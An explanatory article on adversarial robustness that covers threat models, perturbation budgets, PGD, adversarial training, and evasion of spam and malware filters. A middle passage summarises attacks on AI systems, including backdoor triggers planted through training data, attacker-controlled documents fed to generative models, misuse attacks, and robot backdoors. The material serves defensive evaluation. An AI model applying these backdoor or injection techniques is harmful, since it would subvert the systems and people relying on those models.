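# Adversarial robustness relative to threat models and perturbation budgets

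## What does it mean to say that a model is robust?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when somebody alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the terminology comes from work on classifiers. A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or the name of an animal for a photograph. It receives the input as a list of numbers called features. A small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit has 784 features, one brightness value per pixel. An email might become a list of ones and zeros, one for each word in the vocabulary.

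Most classifiers compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score. With only two labels, one score is enough. For example, a spam filter can label an email as spam if its score is above zero and legitimate if it is below zero. The inputs that score exactly zero make up the decision boundary. To train a classifier, its developers choose a loss, a formula that gives a low penalty when the right label scores well and a high penalty when a wrong one does. They adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the average loss over a large set of examples is small. The model's clean accuracy is the share of new, unaltered inputs that it labels correctly.

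Training lowers a model's average loss on ordinary data, with no attacker involved. In their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out that it would be odd to expect the trained model to withstand an attacker, because that is a different problem. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, usually by slightly changing an input that the model gets right. The word "robust" has no definite meaning until someone has specified how large a change the attacker can make and how that change is measured.

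### Spam filters came first

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the research field to 2004, about a decade before it became fashionable in computer vision. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Its naive Bayes filter gave each word a weight reflecting how much more common it was in spam than in legitimate mail, then added up the weights. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 after the spammer added the most useful words.

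The researchers then built a second filter, which allowed for innocent-looking messages being spam that the spammer had disguised in the best available way. It missed 93 spam messages, so the attack no longer gained anything when the spammer could only add words. The second filter did worse when the spammer could swap words for synonyms instead. It missed 164 messages, while the ordinary filter missed 408.

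A year later, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested how much skill the spammer needed. They trained two filters on messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so many spammers already did this that such words had become a sign of spam. A spammer could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 or fewer words that were common in public collections of ordinary English but rare in an archive of spam. A spammer who could send test messages to the filter needed only 30 words.

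The ordinary naive Bayes filter and both of the filters that Lowd and Meek attacked were linear, meaning that the score is a weighted sum of the features. For a while it seemed plausible that more complicated models would be harder to evade. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. Biggio and Roli attribute this low rate to the strategy, which suited linear models. The attacker needed the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), including Šrndić and Laskov, used the gradient to lower the score and evaded nonlinear models too.

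Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, arrived at nearly the same method while studying what image networks learn, not security. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would change the network's answer. According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers expected the object or its background to change visibly. Instead, the altered photographs looked the same as the originals, and a leading network of the time labelled several of them "ostrich". They called such inputs "adversarial examples", a term still in use. They also found that many of the altered images fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies this vulnerability in convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

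### Two definitions

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, give two standard ways to put a number on robustness. Both need a distance $D(x,x')$ between an input $x$ and a changed version $x'$. The first also needs a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest distance that the attacker may go:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

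For an input $x$ with true label $y$, the worst-case loss is the largest loss $L$ that the model's answer $f(x')$ incurs on any version $x'$ within the budget (the perturbation set). The overall measure is the average of this worst-case loss over the inputs the model is likely to meet. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this average is the share of inputs on which an attacker can force an error, and the remaining share is the model's robust accuracy.

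The second definition drops the budget and measures how far the attacker has to go:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x':\,f(x')\ne y} D(x,x')\right]$$

One measure of a model's robustness is the size of the smallest change that causes an error, averaged over inputs. It comes from Szegedy and colleagues' search for such changes. *DeepFool* (2015), a well-known attack on image networks, also defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that alters the label.

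The area under the curve of robust accuracy against the budget, starting from $\epsilon=0$, equals the average smallest change that causes an error. Two models can have the same average but different robust accuracy at a given budget. Suppose that every input to one model needs a change of 0.3 to cause an error, while for another model half the inputs need 0.1 and half need 0.5. The average is 0.3 for both. Against an attacker with a budget of 0.2, the first model makes no errors and the second fails on half its inputs. At a budget of 0.4, the second model is better, because the first fails on every input.

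Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples should be as small as possible, because a real attacker who can make larger changes will make them. They recommend plotting a model's performance against increasing perturbation budgets. Finding the smallest change that fools a model is still useful for studying its sensitivity. For a promise about security, measuring robustness within a stated budget seems clearly preferable, because it accounts for the inputs that are easiest to attack as well as typical ones.

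Both definitions differ sharply from accuracy under random noise. To estimate that, a tester adds noise to a few hundred or a few thousand inputs and counts the errors. No such sampling will find a maximum or a minimum. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials: a tester who runs a million trials has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, while somebody who looks for it deliberately may well find it. (This is one reason to care about worst cases even where there is no attacker.)

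Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random noise on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For one small network, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.065 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.3, more than four times as large, caused errors on only 4.3% of them. With noise of size 1, which leaves the digits barely readable to a person, the network still classified about half of them correctly.

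### The same classifier, three different limits

The distance is usually measured with a norm, a rule for turning a list of changes into a single size. Four are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs. The ℓ0 norm is the number of features that changed, and although it is called a norm, it isn't strictly one.

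A linear classifier shows how much robustness depends on the choice of threat model. Suppose it has 100 features, each with a weight of 1, and an input scores 5 above the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights wants to bring the score down to zero.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may change every feature by up to $\epsilon$. Lowering all 100 features by $\epsilon$ lowers the score by $100\epsilon$, so the attacker reaches the boundary at $\epsilon=0.05$. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker again does best by changing every feature equally. Each feature then moves by $\epsilon/10$, because 100 such changes have a combined length of $\epsilon$. The score falls by $10\epsilon$, and the attacker reaches the boundary at $\epsilon=0.5$. Under an ℓ1 budget, lowering any feature by one unit lowers the score by one unit, so the attacker reaches the boundary at $\epsilon=5$ however the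 change is divided among the features.

Whether this classifier is robust at $\epsilon=0.3$ depends on the norm. It is robust in ℓ2 and ℓ1 but not in ℓ∞, where 0.3 is far above its limit of 0.05. Lowering every feature by 0.05 is a best attack under all three norms, and the classifier's limits are the size of that change in each norm: 0.05 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 5 in ℓ1.

The choice can also change which of two models is more robust. Suppose a second classifier puts a weight of 10 on one feature, ignores the other 99, and also gives its input a score of 5.

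| Budget measured in | Limit with 100 weights of 1 | Limit with one weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | 5 | 0.5 |

The second classifier is ten times as robust as the first in ℓ∞, equally robust in ℓ2, and a tenth as robust in ℓ1. People who defended spam filters before 2010 knew the ℓ1 part of this. Biggio and Roli describe how these defenders tried to spread weight evenly over many words, so that a spammer would have to change more of them. This helps against an attacker who can alter only a few features, but it makes the filter more vulnerable to one who can change all of them slightly.

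The arithmetic relies on the dual norm of the weights, which is the most that a change of size one can move the score. For an ℓ∞ budget it is the sum of the absolute weights, here 100. For ℓ2 it is the Euclidean length of the weights, 10, and for ℓ1 it is the largest absolute weight, 1. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) proves that the worst change within a budget $\epsilon$ moves a linear score by exactly $\epsilon$ times the dual norm, which determines the inner maximum in the first definition. For the second definition, the distance to the boundary is the score divided by the dual norm. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) states that result as a lemma and credits it to Melachrinoudis in 1997.

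If coin flips, rather than an attacker, decide whether each of the 100 features in the first classifier goes up or down by 0.05, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.5. It reaches the boundary only if all 100 changes lower the score, and the odds against that are about $10^{30}$ to one. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) gives the general rule that, with $d$ features, a change in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the worst-case change to cause an error. For 100 features the factor is 10, and for a photograph with 150,000 features it is nearly 400. The paper proves this for linear classifiers and for nonlinear ones whose boundary doesn't curve too much, and its experiments on deep networks fit the rule well. It also finds that an attacker who can search only a random 1% of the dimensions needs a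 change just ten times as long as the worst-case one, which may still be invisible in a large picture.

Real linear models behave the same way. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images. When they moved each pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the error rate rose to 99%. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for much the same reason, because the networks behave almost linearly over short distances and thousands of tiny changes add up. To support this, they used the fast gradient sign method, an attack that treats the network as linear and takes a single step along the signs of the gradient. With the same budget of 0.25, it caused errors on 89.4% of digits in a network that otherwise made very few. This is good evidence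 that the linear picture captures much of how deep networks behave, but the picture gives no exact limit for them because their slopes change along the way and the attacker has to search.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training accounts for the attacker, which ordinary training ignores, by including attacks in the training. Dalvi and colleagues had already designed a filter to account for its opponent's attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed attacked digits into their network's training, which cut its error rate on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size made little difference, with error rates on attacked digits of 86.2% and 90.4% for two versions of the noise. The 17.9% figure counts only errors under a one-step attack, and a stronger attack might have found more.

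Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its standard form, as a problem with a minimum on the outside and a maximum on the inside:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\delta$ is the change the attacker adds, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may choose from. The inner maximum represents the attack, which looks for the most damaging change in $S$ while the model stays fixed. Training is the outer minimum, which adjusts the parameters so that even this change does little damage. Training therefore minimizes the same quantity that the first definition of robustness measures.

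In practice, the developer alternates between the two halves. The developer draws a batch of training examples, attacks each one using the current parameters, updates the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked versions, then repeats with a new batch. Danskin's theorem justifies this update by showing that going downhill on the ordinary loss at the worst input is enough to reduce the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a convexity that neural networks don't have, as the lecture notes state, but the method still works well, although it reduces accuracy and requires more computation.

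Training a linear model against worst-case input changes doesn't require searching for those changes. Biggio and Roli cite a result by Xu and colleagues that, for the widely used linear support vector machine, this training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights, measured in the dual of the norm that limits the input changes. A developer who adds such a penalty is therefore in effect choosing which attacker to train against, even if unintentionally.

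For deep networks somebody has to carry out the inner maximisation, and the usual tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Against an ℓ∞ budget it goes like this:

1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every feature a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
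3. Project: if any feature is now more than $\epsilon$ away from its original value, put it back to exactly $\epsilon$ away.
4. Repeat the step and the projection until the loss stops rising.

In symbols, each round is $x^{t+1}=\Pi_S\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$, where $\Pi_S$ is the projection back into the permitted set.

The attack on the classifier with 100 weights of 1 succeeds in two steps if the budget is 0.06 and the step size is 0.04. The first step lowers every feature by 0.04, which reduces the score from 5 to 1. The second would bring the total change per feature to 0.08, so the projection cuts it back to 0.06, and the classifier errs with a score of −1. More steps would change nothing. A linear model hardly needs multiple steps, because its slopes are the same everywhere. In a deep network the slopes change from point to point, which is why many small steps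 usually work better than one large one.

PGD can still get stuck on a change that is bad but not the worst. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that PGD finds roughly the worst change that any gradient-based attack could find, but they acknowledged that much worse, isolated changes might exist that gradients don't lead to. An error rate under PGD is therefore a lower bound on the true worst-case error rate.

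Both the attack and the training need a specified set $S$ of permitted changes, because the attack maximises over $S$ and step 3 projects onto it. Mądry and colleagues therefore specify the permitted changes first, before making any choice about training. If the budget of 0.06 in the example is an ℓ2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole change to a length of 0.06, the score never falls below 4.4, and the attack fails.

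The set of allowed perturbations need not be a norm ball, either. Biggio and colleagues noted in 2013 that in some applications an attacker can only increase a feature. For example, it may be feasible to add content to a PDF file but not to remove it. If the attacker of the 100-weight classifier is restricted in this way, every permitted change raises the score, so the classifier that failed at a budget of 0.05 withstands a budget of any size.

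## What does a threat model have to state?

A limit on changes to the input only partly describes an attacker. Two people might each be able to add 20 words to an email, one hoping to get spam into an inbox and the other hoping to get a rival's invoices blocked. In their guide, Carlini and colleagues define a threat model as the conditions under which a defence should be secure, and they divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An earlier survey of attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), credits this division to Biggio and Roli, who built on taxonomies by Barreno, Huang and their colleagues.

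### Which errors count

An attacker's least demanding goal is to cause any error. In a targeted attack, the attacker needs one particular wrong answer. Every successful targeted attack also causes an error, so a classifier that withstands attackers who accept any error also withstands targeted ones, but the reverse need not hold. Suppose the smallest change that makes a classifier read a picture of a 3 as an 8 has size 0.1, and the smallest change that makes it read the 3 as a 1 has size 0.4. With a budget of 0.2, the classifier is robust on this picture against an attacker who needs a 1, but not against one who accepts any error.

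In malware (malicious software) detection, often only one kind of error matters to the attacker. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), which presents an attack on Windows malware detectors, explains that attackers profit when a detector passes malware as harmless and gain nothing when it flags a harmless program as malware. A filter that labels every program malicious is perfectly robust against this attacker but useless, so a robustness figure means little without the share of harmless programs that the filter blocks.

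### What the attacker may change

Without any limits, an attacker could flip bits in the stored model, tamper with the code that prepares its inputs, or swap the picture for a different one. Carlini and colleagues put such attacks outside the scope of defences against adversarial examples, so the threat model has to exclude them. Most threat models do this with a small perturbation budget, on the assumption that a small change doesn't alter the true label. The distance measure has to suit the input. When every feature is 0 or 1, limiting the number of changed features works better than an ℓ∞ budget, because an ℓ∞ budget below 1 allows no changes and a budget of 1 allows all of them.

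For malware, the size of the change may not matter. In *MAB-Malware* (2020), an attack on filters for Windows programs, the attacker may make any number of edits of any size as long as the program still does its harm. Even a tiny edit that fools the filter counts as a failure if it breaks the malware. The limit is a test that the altered program has to pass, which can't be reduced to a single number.

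Attackers may also be unable to control the features directly. Research on images usually assumes that the attacker can set each pixel, whereas a malware author edits a program and the detector computes features from it. *Tarallo* (2025) describes an attack on detectors that examine a program's API calls, which are its requests to the operating system. The attacker may only add calls, because deleting or altering existing ones would break the program.

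An attacker who only adds calls to a program can still remove features. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) uses features that record short runs of consecutive calls, and notes that inserting one call changes several of them. Suppose a program calls "open", "read" and "send" in that order, which gives the pairs open–read and read–send. If the attacker inserts a harmless "time" call after "open", the pairs become open–time, time–read and read–send, so open–read disappears. A threat model that only allows features to be added would wrongly exclude this attack.

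### What the attacker knows, and what the defender may hide

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning, arguing that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, even when the attacker has no direct access to the model. A defence that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse may not be true.

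The defender may still keep a small secret, as cryptographers do with keys, if they can replace it efficiently when it leaks and an attacker cannot extract any information about it by sending queries.

Adding one fixed random vector to a classifier's scores fails the second condition. Suppose the underlying scores for an input are 2.0 and 1.0, the secret vector is (0.3, −0.1), and the classifier returns 2.3 and 0.9. An attacker who can work out the underlying scores can recover the secret from one query by subtracting them from the returned scores. The defender could easily choose a new vector, but the attacker could extract that one just as quickly.

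If the defender draws a new random vector for each query, the same subtraction reveals only a vector that the defender will not use again. The attacker may know the distribution and still be unable to predict the next draw, so fresh randomness is a legitimate secret, though not necessarily a strong defence. If the random vectors average zero, an attacker can send the same input 100 times and average the replies, which typically reduces the noise to a tenth of its level in a single reply.

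### An inventory in place of "white-box" and "grey-box"

Researchers usually summarise the attacker's knowledge in a word or two. "White-box" is fairly clear, but "black-box" can mean that the attacker sees scores, only labels, or nothing. "Grey-box" is even less precise. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses it both for attackers who know a model's architecture but not its parameters, and for attackers who know both but not the training data. In *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, a grey-box attacker knows which features the detector uses, but not its training data or the classifier itself. The attacker in *Mate! Are You Really Aware?* (2021), a framework for testing malware detectors, knows everything about one detector and nothing about the actual target.

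Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, propose an inventory of information in four categories: the model, the data, the training and the defence. The table below follows it and adds a row for randomness because of the point about secrets.

| What the attacker may know | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Architecture | The exact design; a list of candidates that includes it; nothing |
| Parameters (weights) | All of them; none |
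| Training data | The training set itself; other data from the same distribution; unrelated data; none |
| Training procedure | All of it; some facts, such as the loss; nothing |
| Defence | The method and its settings; the method only; a list of candidates; nothing |
| Randomness | The actual draws; only their distribution |
| Queries | The number allowed |
| Form of output | Scores; labels only |

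Fenaux and Kerschbaum make the entries comparable by representing each as an oracle, an imaginary device that gives the attacker a specified piece of information on request. Query oracles also count how many queries remain. One oracle dominates another if the attacker can efficiently compute the second's answer from the first's. For a model $M$ and an input $x$, the score oracle $O_S$ returns $M(x)$, and the label oracle $O_L$ returns the label with the highest score, $\arg\max M(x)$. An attacker can find the label from the scores by picking the highest, but cannot recover the scores from the label. The score oracle therefore dominates the label oracle, written $O_L \sqsubset O_S$.

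Many types of access can't be ranked against each other because neither includes the other. For example, an attacker can know a model's architecture without seeing its labels, or see the labels without knowing the architecture. An attacker who has both has a combined oracle, and the threat model has to list both items. A single scale from black-box through grey-box to white-box therefore can't rank every kind of access.

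The inventory shows differences between attackers that the usual terms hide. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained networks against three attackers that they called black-box. Fenaux and Kerschbaum record all three as knowing the training data and the original training procedure, so none is close to an outsider who knows nothing about the model. Two also know the exact architecture and can see scores, though one of these two doesn't know about the defence. The third has only a list of possible architectures.

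Fenaux and Kerschbaum also collected 83 papers on attacks against image classifiers, all from 2022 or later. None of the attacks used any information about a defence, so they are weak evidence of what an attacker could do by tailoring an attack to a defence.

They compiled error rates from these papers for undefended classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The rate was 99.5% for an attack that used only labels under an ℓ2 limit, 98.5% for one that used scores under an ℓ0 limit, and 97.1% for one that used the parameters under an ℓ∞ limit. Because the budgets differed, these rates don't show that knowing less helps an attacker. Under the same budget, the best attack with the parameters must do at least as well as the best attack with only scores or labels, since anyone with the parameters can compute every score and label.

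Even when attackers have equal knowledge, their error rates aren't comparable if their budgets differ. In three attacks, the attackers made no queries to the target. They knew the training data, the training procedure and a list of possible architectures, and they attacked substitute models in the hope that the altered images would fool the target too. The average error rates were 72%, 80% and 93%. The most successful attack could change each pixel by up to 10/256 of the brightness range, another could replace 1,024 pixels, and the paper on the third gave no budget. Fenaux and Kerschbaum suspect that the best attack did better partly because of its algorithm and partly because of the difference in budgets, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

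### Attackers who do more than alter an input

Evasion, which means altering the input to a trained model, is only one kind of attack in the NIST taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want to cause wrong answers (an integrity violation), make the system slow or unavailable, or extract private information. For generative AI, which produces content such as text or images, they add a fourth goal called misuse, which means getting the system to produce what its owner has tried to prevent.

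For predictive systems such as classifiers, they list six capabilities:

- control of some of the training data
- control of the model's parameters
- control of the inputs to the finished model
- control of the source code
- access to the model through queries
- a "label limit", which is really a restriction, under which the attacker may add training examples but not choose their labels

An evasion attack requires control only of the trained model's inputs. A backdoor attack usually also requires control of training data. The attacker adds examples that train the model to respond to a trigger, then includes that trigger in an input after training. With generative AI, an attacker may also control a document or web page that the model will process while doing a task for someone else. Query access also varies, for example in whether users can adjust the output's randomness or see its probabilities.

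Two surveys from October 2026 extend the list. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers models that predict the consequences of actions, which robots and other systems use for planning. Its threat models have six parts: the objective; the stage of the attack; the point of access; knowledge; capability and budget; and persistence and adaptivity. The last part includes whether the attacker can change strategy in response to a defence and whether the effects survive an update or a return to an earlier version.

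A threat model can separate permission to read a model from permission to change it. In ARB4WM, the attacker uses a model's internal calculations to design altered images but cannot change the model. In TrojanWorld, the attacker changes the model's parameters in advance and later activates the change with an object in the scene. Calling both attackers "white-box" would describe what they know but not whether they can change the model, which is the biggest difference between them.

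*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, adds physical proximity and control over communication and timing. For example, an attacker might delay or replay a robot's sensor readings without changing their content. The survey also warns about loose labels. EDPA's designers call their attack on robots model-agnostic because it doesn't depend on how the model produces actions, but the attacker still needs access to the image encoder's internal representations.

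Both surveys hold that an attack success rate is meaningful only under a stated threat model. Gao and colleagues add that rates under different threat models or for different goals aren't directly comparable. One attack in their survey uses a small visual patch to reduce a robot's task success by up to 100%. Another, a backdoor, makes robots carry out a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker and succeeds 58.4% of the time on average. These percentages don't show which attack is stronger, because the backdoor requires influence over training and gives the attacker control of the robot, while the patch only makes the robot fail. Wang and colleagues say that budgets aren't directly comparable either, because a share of poisoned training data, a limit on pixel changes and a number of queries restrict different resources.

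If one threat model allows the attacker at least as much as another in every respect, a defence that withstands the first attacker also withstands the second. If each allows more than the other in some respect, withstanding one attacker does not imply withstanding the other.

### A threat model for a malware filter, line by line

The specification below is invented, but its main limits come from *Single-Shot Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Against Malware Detectors* (2021). The attacker gets one submission, sees no scores, does not know the detector's parameters and must add less than 10 KB of data.

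| Line | Specification |
|---|---|
| System | A filter that reads the bytes of a Windows program without running it |
| Goal | The filter labels a malicious program harmless; the opposite error doesn't count |
| Stage | After training; the attacker cannot influence the training data or the filter |
| Permitted changes | Adding bytes to the end of the file; the program must still do the same harm |
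| Budget | Less than 10 KB added |
| Architecture and features | Known |
| Parameters | Unknown |
| Training data | Unknown, but the attacker has a collection of similar programs |
| Defence | Known, including the distribution of its random draws |
| Randomness | A fresh draw for each submission, which the attacker cannot see |
| Queries | One submission, with no trials beforehand |
| Form of output | Label only |

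Suppose the best attack testers can find gives each altered program a 5% chance of getting past the filter, depending on the random draw. The defender reports that the filter stops this attacker 95% of the time.

If the attacker submits the same file 20 times and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets through is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. With 100 submissions it is over 99%. The filter is unchanged, and the attacker doesn't need to learn anything from the replies.

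Returning scores instead of labels would make no difference to an attacker with only one submission, who cannot use the reply. With many submissions it could matter a great deal, because the attacker could see from the score whether each edit had helped, even while the label remained "malicious". According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.

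The line on parameters is the hardest to defend because parameters do poorly on both conditions for a legitimate secret. Replacing them means retraining the filter, and attackers can use queries to build a model that behaves similarly. If the parameters are known, the attacker can run a private copy of the filter and try any number of altered files on it before making the single permitted submission, so the limit on queries offers little protection. Assuming that the parameters are unknown can therefore weaken a defence claim, but it can strengthen an attack result, because the attack succeeded without them.

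A robustness claim can mean very little if the threat model permits only changes that the classifier ignores. For example, a malware filter that ignored everything after the normal end of a program would be perfectly robust to bytes added there, whatever the budget. It might still fail against the attacker in *MAB-Malware*, who can edit any part of the file as long as the malware keeps working. It would also miss malicious code stored in the part it ignored.

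If the attacker's goal is broadened to causing any error, someone who pads a competitor's harmless program until the filter blocks it also counts as an attacker. The testers measured the 95% on malicious programs only, so it doesn't measure robustness to this attack.

Changing the stage of the attack also changes what "the filter" refers to. *RAMP* (2026) describes an attack on malware detectors that their developers regularly update with new samples. The attacker adds a limited number of specially made files to the data for the next update. The attacker cannot change the files' labels, but can query the current detector and see its scores. The attacker wants the updated detector to pass any malware that contains a chosen trigger while still working normally on other files. Under the original specification, the 95% applies only to the filter as it was before such an update.

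## How is the size of a perturbation budget chosen?

Much of the research on robust image classifiers uses a perturbation budget of 8/255 or 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. A digital image usually stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each red, green and blue value in the image by up to 8 on the original scale, which is about 3% of the full range.

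The figure of 8/255 comes from work on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their CIFAR-10 networks at this budget in 2017. They wanted the permitted changes to reflect how similar two images look, but they didn't explain why they set the limit at 8/255. Testing new attacks on their published models then became common practice, according to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. The leaderboard uses 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took these figures from earlier papers, assuming that changes of this size should not alter the true label.

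A shared budget is useful because robust accuracies at different budgets aren't comparable, but that doesn't make 8/255 the right choice. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, uses 8/255 for most of its datasets because earlier work did. For greyscale images of tissue, the researchers based the budget on the images themselves, lowering it to 3/255 to avoid accidentally changing the true label.

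The ℓ2 budget has a similar history. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) calls 0.5 a "relatively standard benchmark" for CIFAR-10 and increases it for larger images in proportion to the square root of the number of values. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so its budget is seven times as large, or 3.5. This rule keeps the typical change per value the same, but it also keeps whatever was arbitrary about the 0.5. The researchers got almost the same results with a CIFAR-10 budget of 1.0, though they were using robust classifiers to generate images rather than to resist attacks.

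### Neither budget contains the other

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If the attacker changes every one of them by 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 1.74,$$

more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget. To stay within 0.5 while changing all the values equally, the attacker could move each by only about 2.3/255. Alternatively, the attacker could move 254 of the values by 8/255 and leave the other 2,818 as they were.

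An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can also apply all of it to one value, changing it by half the brightness range, about 16 times as much as 8/255. So a faint pattern over the whole picture can fit the ℓ∞ budget but exceed the ℓ2 one, while a large change to a single value can do the opposite.

Raising the ℓ2 budget to 1.74 would include every change that the ℓ∞ budget allows. It would also let the attacker turn one pixel from black to white, since a change of 1 in each of the pixel's three color values has an ℓ2 norm of $\sqrt{3}\approx1.73$.

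The number of values matters for ImageNet too. At 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, although each value moves only half as far as in the CIFAR-10 example. An ℓ∞ budget restricts each value separately, so Croce and colleagues apply the same 4/255 to every ImageNet classifier, regardless of resolution. A fixed ℓ2 budget would allow less change per value as the resolution rose.

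### The label is supposed to survive

To calculate robust accuracy, testers compare the model's answer on the altered image with the label of the original. The comparison is only fair if the alteration hasn't changed what the image shows. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to justify any norm bound they place on the attacker, and point out that some bounds are too large. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues noticed that an earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. The attack in that paper must have been too weak to find the grey image.

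Researchers often defend small budgets by calling the changes imperceptible, which is doubtful for 8/255. In a test reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025), participants almost always missed the smallest alterations to images but noticed stronger ones with some consistency. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) had put the limit of visibility on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, based on the researchers' own judgement of examples. People asked to look for alterations may well notice more than people who aren't.

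Visible changes needn't alter the label, though, since a grainy picture of a frog is still a picture of a frog. According to the 2021 paper, people stop recognising the class at about 30/255. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which changes of 25/255 could reliably fool people labelling CIFAR-10 pictures and changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another. So 8/255 probably preserves the label of most CIFAR-10 pictures with some room to spare. This can't be guaranteed for every picture, because a small change may be enough to alter the label of one that is already ambiguous.

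The direction of a change matters as well as its size. Tramèr and colleagues cite an ImageNet example in which a pattern of size 16/255 makes a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Random noise of the same size has no meaning.

### Too small and too large at once

A budget that is too small leaves out harmless changes that the classifier ought to tolerate. If the budget is too large, it includes changes that alter the input's meaning, and a classifier has to give the wrong answer on those changed inputs to count as robust.

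Even for a single image, there may be no budget size that includes invisible changes but excludes those that replace the object. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19. They then added random noise of the same length to the original photograph, and the noise was invisible. Any ℓ2 budget large enough to include the noise therefore also includes the pineapple. The same problem will arise in any collection of images that contains small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

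The problem would disappear under a distance that puts every image closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Anyone who had one could classify every image correctly by taking one labelled example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example.

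### Digits that changed their meaning

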